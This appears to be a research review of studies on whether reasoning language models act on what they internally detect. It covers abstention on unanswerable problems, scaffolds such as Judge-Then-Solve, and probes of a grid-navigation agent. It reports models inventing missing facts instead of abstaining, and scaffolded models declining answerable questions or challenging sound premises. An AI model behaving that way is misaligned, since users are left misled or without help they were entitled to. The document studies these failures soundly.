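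Liu and colleagues got more informative results from probes, which they trained to separate answerable from unanswerable problems using activations sampled throughout the reasoning. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80 percent by the end for most models. The models abstained much less often than that, so the probes must have correctly classified many unanswerable problems on which the models failed to abstain. The probes may have relied partly on the text, though, since a problem is easy to classify when the model keeps writing that something is missing.

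*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows how much of this kind of signal can come from the wording of the questions. On SelfAware, a standard set of answerable and unanswerable questions, probes on five models reached AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier that saw only the words of each question reached 0.87. Wagner then used real questions from an internet forum, some of which rest on a false assumption. On these, the words alone gave 0.59, signals from the activations gave 0.69 to 0.78, and asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave at most 0.67. The internal signal is real but much weaker than SelfAware suggests.

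*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports that signals that information is missing carry over between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason. A probe that works on incomplete mathematics problems may therefore be of little help with questions that nobody can answer.

### A warning in the middle of the reasoning

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the models could act on the flaw. Whenever the probe classified a problem as unanswerable, they inserted a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to stop and say "I don't know" if it was. They then made the model finish.

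| Model | Abstained before | Abstained with the warning | Correct on answerable problems before | Correct with the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9 | 60.9 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1 | 73.9 | 69.7 | 67.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0 | 74.3 | 70.4 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2 | 75.3 | 60.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 |

The warning mattered more than stopping early. When stopped early without a warning, the distilled Llama model abstained in only 26.1 percent of cases and invented missing facts more often than before.

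The result shows that these models can abstain midway through a failing chain of reasoning, but the warning gives them information they might not have worked out themselves. Its timing depends on a probe trained on 2,000 labelled pairs of problems. A version without the probe, which gave the warning as soon as the model's interim answer was "I don't know", raised abstention to 53.1 percent in the distilled Llama model and 67.3 percent in Qwen3-8B. It raised abstention much less in the distilled Qwen-7B model, to 41.6 percent. In the first two models, therefore, most of the gain was available from answers the model would already give if asked.

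*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) later found a larger drawback to the probe method, an over-abstention rate of 33.3 percent on Qwen3-4B. Training the model with a reward for efficient reasoning instead gave a rate of 18.4 percent and slightly better abstention.

### Does training for reasoning make it worse?

AbstentionBench covers 20 datasets, with questions that are incomplete, outdated, subjective, based on a false premise or impossible for anyone to answer. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24 percent on average, and abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions, where the training made the models more accurate.

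The researchers also tested Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved through the first two stages, which use example replies and human preferences, and fell after the third, which rewards answers that a program can verify. For questions that lack a key detail, abstention had already dropped sharply in the first stage. The researchers suggest this was because the training examples contained few incomplete questions.

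Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention on incomplete questions stayed flat in one dataset and got worse in another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. As in the study by Fan and colleagues, the chains of thought expressed more uncertainty than the final answers.

The pattern isn't universal. In Fan and colleagues' tests, o1 abstained on 55.7 percent of the incomplete school problems, more than GPT-4o (46.9 percent) or any other model whose result is available. In the study's clearest comparison, however, training Qwen2.5-32B on reasoning examples to produce s1.1 reduced its abstention rate from 44.0 to 16.0 percent. Training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 50 of DeepSeek-R1's replies to undefined formulas also made it write longer replies and abstain less on school problems.

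Reasoning training therefore often makes models less willing to abstain, but the results for o1 suggest that the effect depends on how developers do the training. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### A required judgement before the solution

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, found that a fixed procedure made models abstain more often, whereas it should make abstention rarer if structure kept models from using what they detect. They used a language model to judge whether a chain of thought recognised that information was missing, and separately recorded whether the final answer abstained. One of their remedies was a prompt that told the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information.

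The other, Judge-Then-Solve, is a full scaffold. Before it starts solving, the model must write a block that reviews the context, checks it for gaps and labels the question answerable or unanswerable. If the label is "unanswerable", the model must stop. The researchers trained models to follow this layout and rewarded answers that agreed with the label. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

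| Version | Noticed the flaw | Abstained | Abstained once noticed | Correct on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3 | 18.6 | 41.1 | 91.8 |
| Prompt to check first | 56.5 | 52.7 | 93.3 | 89.1 |
| Training without the layout | 64.7 | 52.7 | 81.4 | 90.3 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7 | 88.5 | 99.8 | 86.8 |

A second model, Qwen3-30B, abstained in 40.0 percent of the cases where it noticed the flaw. This rose to 90.4 percent with the prompt and 99.3 percent with Judge-Then-Solve. The figures near 100 are partly a direct result of the training, which rewards an answer that matches the label. The prompt result is more informative because, with no change to their weights, the models went from usually ignoring a flaw they had written about to usually acting on it.

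With Judge-Then-Solve, the distilled model also declined 7.6 percent of the questions that do have an answer, whereas the original declined none. Wagner found a much worse trade-off with the forum questions. An instruction to check premises made the model challenge sound and false ones alike, with a false-challenge rate of 57 percent. Using a probe to decide when to give the instruction tripled the precision of the challenges. So a scaffold can make a model act on a flaw it detects reliably, but it can also make the model object at random when the signal in its output is weak.

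### Cues outside the explicit task

People who concentrate on one task can miss something obvious in front of them, an effect known as *inattentional blindness*. *MixRea* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models for a similar effect. Each of its 2,246 items has a short story, a question and four pairs of events to choose from. The question states one condition, the story contains a second clue that the question doesn't mention, and only one pair fits both.

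Models handled the explicit condition correctly 82 to 93 percent of the time and the unmentioned clue 55 to 77 percent of the time. They ignored the clue in 9 to 20 percent of cases. Asking ten of the models to reason step by step changed their accuracy by −1.8 to +2.6 points, and a prompt designed to recover overlooked relations raised it by up to 5.3 points.

Cai and colleagues attribute the errors to inattentional blindness, mainly because the models' explanations focus on the question. But the standard prompt asks for the answer first, so unless a model reasons beforehand, its explanation can't have influenced its answer. The clue may also be harder to interpret than the explicit condition. To show that the task draws attention away from the clue, the researchers would have to ask about it alone and find that the models then interpreted it correctly. They measured no activations, so the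 models may never have represented the clues they overlooked.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 67.9 percent of the items correctly, but it got every item about a story right for only 42.8 percent of the stories. The lower figure mostly follows from the item accuracy, so it is weak evidence of erratic reasoning. With about three items per story, a model with the same accuracy that made its mistakes independently would get every item right for only around 30 percent of the stories.

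### Suppressed or never trained

There are two main explanations for why a model detects a missing premise and answers anyway. Pursuing an answer might suppress the signal that something is wrong, or training might never have taught the model to act on that signal.

The probe results fit suppression poorly if suppression means that the information fades. Liu and colleagues' probes became more accurate as the models worked towards an answer, and the reasoning chains that Fan and colleagues examined contained repeated expressions of doubt over thousands of tokens. Both findings are compatible with a milder version of suppression, in which the information persists but the model's tendency to answer outweighs it. This would also explain why more thinking failed to help s1.1.

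The changes across training favour the second explanation. Abstention fell after the stage that rewarded verifiable answers, and it rose from 18.6 to 52.7 percent when Gu and colleagues rewarded the distilled Qwen model for abstaining on incomplete questions. But a prompt alone achieved the same 52.7 percent, so these models could already abstain, and "never taught" is too strong. They seem to have learned to give a definite answer by default. Rewarding correct answers would encourage this if every training question had one. Permission to abstain doesn't always overcome that default, since Liu and colleagues' prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know" and the weakest model still rarely said it.

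The explanations overlap, because training could itself produce the pull towards answering. An experiment could still distinguish a loss of information from a learned habit. Researchers would give a model the same incomplete problems under two prompts, one demanding a final number and the other asking only for a description of what the problem states, and train a new probe for each. If the probe detected the missing premise less accurately under the first prompt, the demand for an answer would be suppressing the representation. If the probes detected it equally well under both prompts but the model mentioned it only under the second, the fault would lie in how the model has learned to use that information.

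## A navigation agent probed before and after it reasons

If reasoning destroys information, probes should recover less of it after a model reasons than before. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B before and after it reasoned as it moved through a grid towards a goal. After reasoning, the probes recovered less about the map and more about the next move. This fits the idea that reasoning narrows what a model represents, but it doesn't show that the model lost or ignored anything it needed.

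### The grid and the probes

The model receives the whole grid as text, with one token per cell marking a wall, an open space, the goal or the model's own position. It reasons briefly, gives one move (up, down, left or right) as a JSON object, and then receives the updated grid. The grids are 7 to 15 cells wide and range from empty rooms to mazes. On the smallest grids, 97.3 percent of its moves were on a shortest path, and on the largest, 78.7 percent were. The prompt fixes the output format but not how the model reasons, and the instructions are the same before and after it reasons. The study can therefore show an effect of reasoning, but not of a structured reasoning prompt.

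The researchers recorded activations at three formatting tokens just before the reasoning and three just before the answer. A map probe took these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as wall, open, agent, goal or outside the grid. Running it on every cell produced a decoded map. A second probe, a small transformer, predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so it could not build a plausible route from its own earlier predictions.

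### A nonlinear probe and a linear one

A nonlinear probe classified about 70 percent of map cells correctly, while a linear probe reached 39.1 percent at best, on the largest grids. In a conference poster, Arghal and colleagues report that the linear probe reached only 20.3 percent on the smallest grids. They conclude that the model encodes the map nonlinearly.

The design of the linear probe may explain its failure. Its score for label $c$ at cell $(x, y)$ has the form

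$$s_c(h, x, y) = w_c \cdot h + a_c x + b_c y + k_c$$

The activation $h$ is the same for every cell in a grid, so it adds the same amount to a label's score everywhere. Along any row, the difference between the "agent" and "open" scores can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant. The probe therefore can't label one cell as the agent and the cells on both sides of it as open, even if $h$ encodes the agent's position perfectly. A fairer test would use a linear probe to predict the agent's row and column from $h$ alone.

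The 70 percent also needs a baseline. Nonlinear probes can learn a task themselves, as Hewitt and Liang showed with random tags, and this probe also receives the coordinates as input. If the outer cells are always walls, as they are in the prompt's example, a probe can classify 24 of the 49 cells in the smallest grid without using the activations.

The results for the agent and the goal are more informative, because their positions vary. The probe labelled the agent's true cell "agent" 72 to 100 percent of the time, depending on grid size. But it also gave that label to so many neighbouring cells that only 12 to 21 percent of its "agent" labels were right. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the agent's true position.

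The activations therefore contain the agent's rough position. The model's layers are also nonlinear, so they could use information that a linear probe can't decode, but the nonlinear probe's success doesn't show that they do.

### Less of the map, more of the next move

| Decoded correctly (percent) | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| All cells of the map | 75 | 60 |
| The agent's cell | 85 | 55 |
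| The goal's cell | 83 | 56 |
| Open cells | 81 | 51 |
| Walls | 68 | 68 |
| The next move | 41.5 | 66.5 |

The default map probe was fitted to activations from before reasoning. If the researchers reused it afterwards, some of the drop may only mean that the information had moved. Reasoning also didn't weaken every kind of spatial information. The distance to the goal became slightly easier to decode, with the nonlinear probe's average error falling from 3.16 to 2.67 steps.

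For sequences of up to four moves, the plan probe did better after reasoning. For longer sequences, it did better before reasoning, which is the evidence that the earlier activations hold longer plans. But it predicted the first five moves correctly in only 7.3 percent of cases, at most about 22 of the 300 test trajectories, and the first seven in 3.8 percent. Random guessing would get five moves right 0.1 percent of the time, but that is easy to beat because an agent in an open room often repeats the same move.

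By the end of its reasoning, the model gives its chosen next move a probability close to 1, yet the probe identified that move only two thirds of the time. Since the probes can miss information the model has, their lower accuracy on the map after reasoning is poor evidence that the model no longer represents the map.

### Selection or neglect?

The fall in map accuracy could mean that the model usefully limits the last tokens to what it needs to produce a move, or that it still needs the wider map but fails to use it. Probe accuracy would fall in both cases.

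The architecture makes selection plausible. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so later reasoning can't change them. The new tokens carry less of the map that the probe read before the reasoning, but that map and the grid's tokens are still there when the model answers, and attention can retrieve information from them.

A behavioural test could distinguish selection from neglect. After the model has reasoned, researchers would tell it that its chosen cell is now blocked, or that the goal has moved, and ask for a new move. They would ask the same question in runs without the earlier reasoning. Under selection, the model should do about equally well with or without the earlier reasoning, whereas under neglect it should do worse after reasoning and often stick to its original move.

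Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, ran part of such a test with the same model on a 9-by-9 grid with a key and a locked door. Probes again recovered less after reasoning. Their accuracy fell from 34.8 to 13.1 percent on the agent's exact location, and from 100 to 89.5 percent on whether it held the key. The researchers also interrupted the reasoning to ask the model about its surroundings. Its answers were 82.8 percent accurate before its preferred move stopped changing and 83.0 percent accurate afterward. This favours selection, although the model could have reread the grid to answer, and the questions did not cover exactly the same interval as the probes.

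Some of their other results look more like neglect. In 66 of the 161 cases where the model's preferred move changed from good to bad, its answers to all six questions about the current state stayed correct. Knowing the current state isn't enough to find the best route, so some of these 66 may be planning errors. Three other cases are clearer, because the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then moved that way. The researchers present these three only as illustrations, so they don't show how common such errors are.

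The written reasoning also strongly influenced the model's choice of move. When Okcu and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with text from a different decision, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that suited the transplanted text and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move, even though the prompt still showed the real grid. The text can therefore outweigh the grid. But a model normally writes about the grid in its prompt, so this result doesn't show how often its own reasoning misleads it.

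### A gap that vague beliefs can shrink

Okcu and colleagues also report that moves became more consistent with the decoded state after reasoning. Their measure is the *belief-action gap*:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a'))\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}\left[g(T(s,a))\right]$$

Here $q$ is the probes' probability distribution over possible states $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the state that move $a$ leads to, and $g$ is the value of a state, inferred from the model's choices. The gap is zero when the model picks the move with the highest expected value. It fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after.

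A more spread-out $q$ can shrink this gap without any change in behaviour. Suppose that moving left is worth 1 in one state and 0 in another, and that moving right is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If the model moves left while $q$ puts all its probability on the second state, the gap is 1. If $q$ gives both states equal probability, the two moves have the same expected value and the gap is 0. $q$ was more spread out after reasoning, which may explain some of the fall in the gap.

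The inferred values are also unreliable. Before reasoning, they predicted only 29.2 percent of moves in held-out data, against 25 percent for guessing.

### Did the agent act on its decoded map?

Arghal and colleagues compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the map that a probe decoded before the agent reasoned. On average, 82.5 percent of the moves were optimal on that map and 86.9 percent were optimal on the true grid, so the true grid accounts for the agent's behaviour better. They suggest that choosing a single cell for the agent and one for the goal discards the probe's uncertainty.

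The paper also reports an agreement of 83.9 percent, which it defines as the share of moves that are optimal on both maps. That share can't exceed the 82.5 percent of moves that are optimal on the decoded map alone, so the figure must measure something else.

Of the moves that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. The researchers attribute these errors to inaccurate beliefs. If so, the model was using its internal representation, which was wrong. But some wrong moves would be right even on an unrelated map. In an open room with the goal diagonally ahead, for example, two of the four moves are optimal. The share of wrong moves that were right on the decoded map was 88.4 percent in grids with few walls and 37.4 percent in mazes, where usually only one move is optimal. Repeating the comparison with maps decoded from other grids would show how much of the agreement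 is due to chance.

Activation patching didn't show that the agent uses the decoded map either. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid and patched activations between the two versions. Patching one layer at a time changed none of 456 moves, even at the tokens where the probes had decoded the map. Patching all layers at once changed the move, but only at the grid's own tokens or the token just before the answer. Patching the grid's tokens is much like showing the model the other grid, and patching the token before the answer is much like copying the answer from the other version.

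### Decoding the answer as the reasoning grows

The navigation probes mostly recovered information from the model's input. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) probed for the correct answer instead, mainly in seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a linear classifier on the final layer, together with a small change to the token embeddings, and tested it at successive points in the written reasoning.

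The answer became easier to decode on competition mathematics and on Zebra puzzles, which ask who lives in which house given a list of clues. The increase was largest in models trained to reason. Decoding accuracy stayed roughly flat on factual questions. It generally fell on MuseD, a set of long deductions from statements such as "All S are Q", and fell most in the strong reasoning models.

MuseD comes closest to showing that reasoning damages a right answer the model already had. Before any reasoning, probes on the base model scored between 92 and 100 percent on the true/false questions. However, the probes may have learned part of the task themselves, since a probe on a model with random weights scored 55 and 57 percent on two of the four-way versions, where guessing would give 25. The drop in probe accuracy after reasoning could also mean that the probe is harder to train when thousands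 of tokens separate the premises from the question. If the drop is real, it is evidence that the model lost the information rather than failed to use it, because the probe did worse too.

After reasoning, the probes generally still beat the models' written answers. Zhang and colleagues see this as untapped potential, but their probes were trained on up to 20,000 labelled problems. Probe readings taken before the reasoning barely predicted whether the final answer would be right, with AUROCs below 0.6 on the hardest true/false questions, so the models weren't simply writing out an answer they had from the start.

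The meaning of the reasoning seems to cause the change. Replacing the reasoning with dots, the question repeated, or reasoning about an unrelated problem did not make the answer easier to decode. When one model read another's reasoning, the reader's probe accuracy moved towards the writer's.

Some of the increase may be trivial, since a probe can read the answer from the text once the reasoning states it. *Why2Speak* (2026) warns about this problem. In its tests, during the first three quarters of the reasoning, a model's decision was hardly more readable from the activations than from the input text alone, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.68. At the end, the AUROC jumped to 0.976.

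### Learning what disguised words mean

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the model has to work out what the words mean. In BlocksWorld, a standard planning problem, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. A disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the vocabulary, so "pick up" becomes "attack" and "on top of" becomes "craves". The reasoning model QwQ-32B solved 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 percent of the disguised ones.

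The researchers averaged the activations at the tokens that name an action $a$, giving a vector $r_a$, and subtracted the average over the set $A$ of all actions:

$$\tilde{r}_a = r_a - \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a' \in A} r_{a'}$$

They then compared these vectors across 14 different sets of disguised names. As the model reasoned, the vectors for the same action under different names became more alike, levelling off at around 7,000 tokens, while the vectors for different actions moved apart. The model's activations increasingly reflected what an action does in the puzzle rather than what its name usually means.

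Steering gave some evidence that the model uses these improved representations. Adding refined vectors, taken from late in successful chains, to an early part of new chains raised accuracy by a few points on average and by up to 10. In early layers, random vectors also helped, perhaps because they weakened the misleading everyday meanings. From layer 20 on, the refined vectors did better than random ones. Subtracting the refined vectors lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting vectors for other actions.

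The base model behind QwQ-32B showed almost the same change when it read QwQ's reasoning. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the content of the text matters more than which model reads it.

### When reasoning enriches and when it narrows

The three studies are easier to reconcile when compared by what they decoded. Zebra answers, mathematics answers and the next move in the grid all became easier to decode, and the model had to work each of them out. So did the meanings of the disguised actions, which the model needed at every step of its plan. The grid map became harder to decode at tokens where the model needed only one move. Reasoning may therefore make information easier to decode when the model still has to compute or use it, and harder to decode when the next output no longer requires it. MuseD doesn't fit this pattern, because there the required answer became harder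 to decode.

Researchers could use the navigation agent to test directly whether the required output determines how much of the map the final activations retain. They would ask for the whole route in one run and a single move in another, on the same grids, and fit new probes after the reasoning in each. If the map stayed readable only when the model had to give the whole route, that would show that the required output makes the difference.
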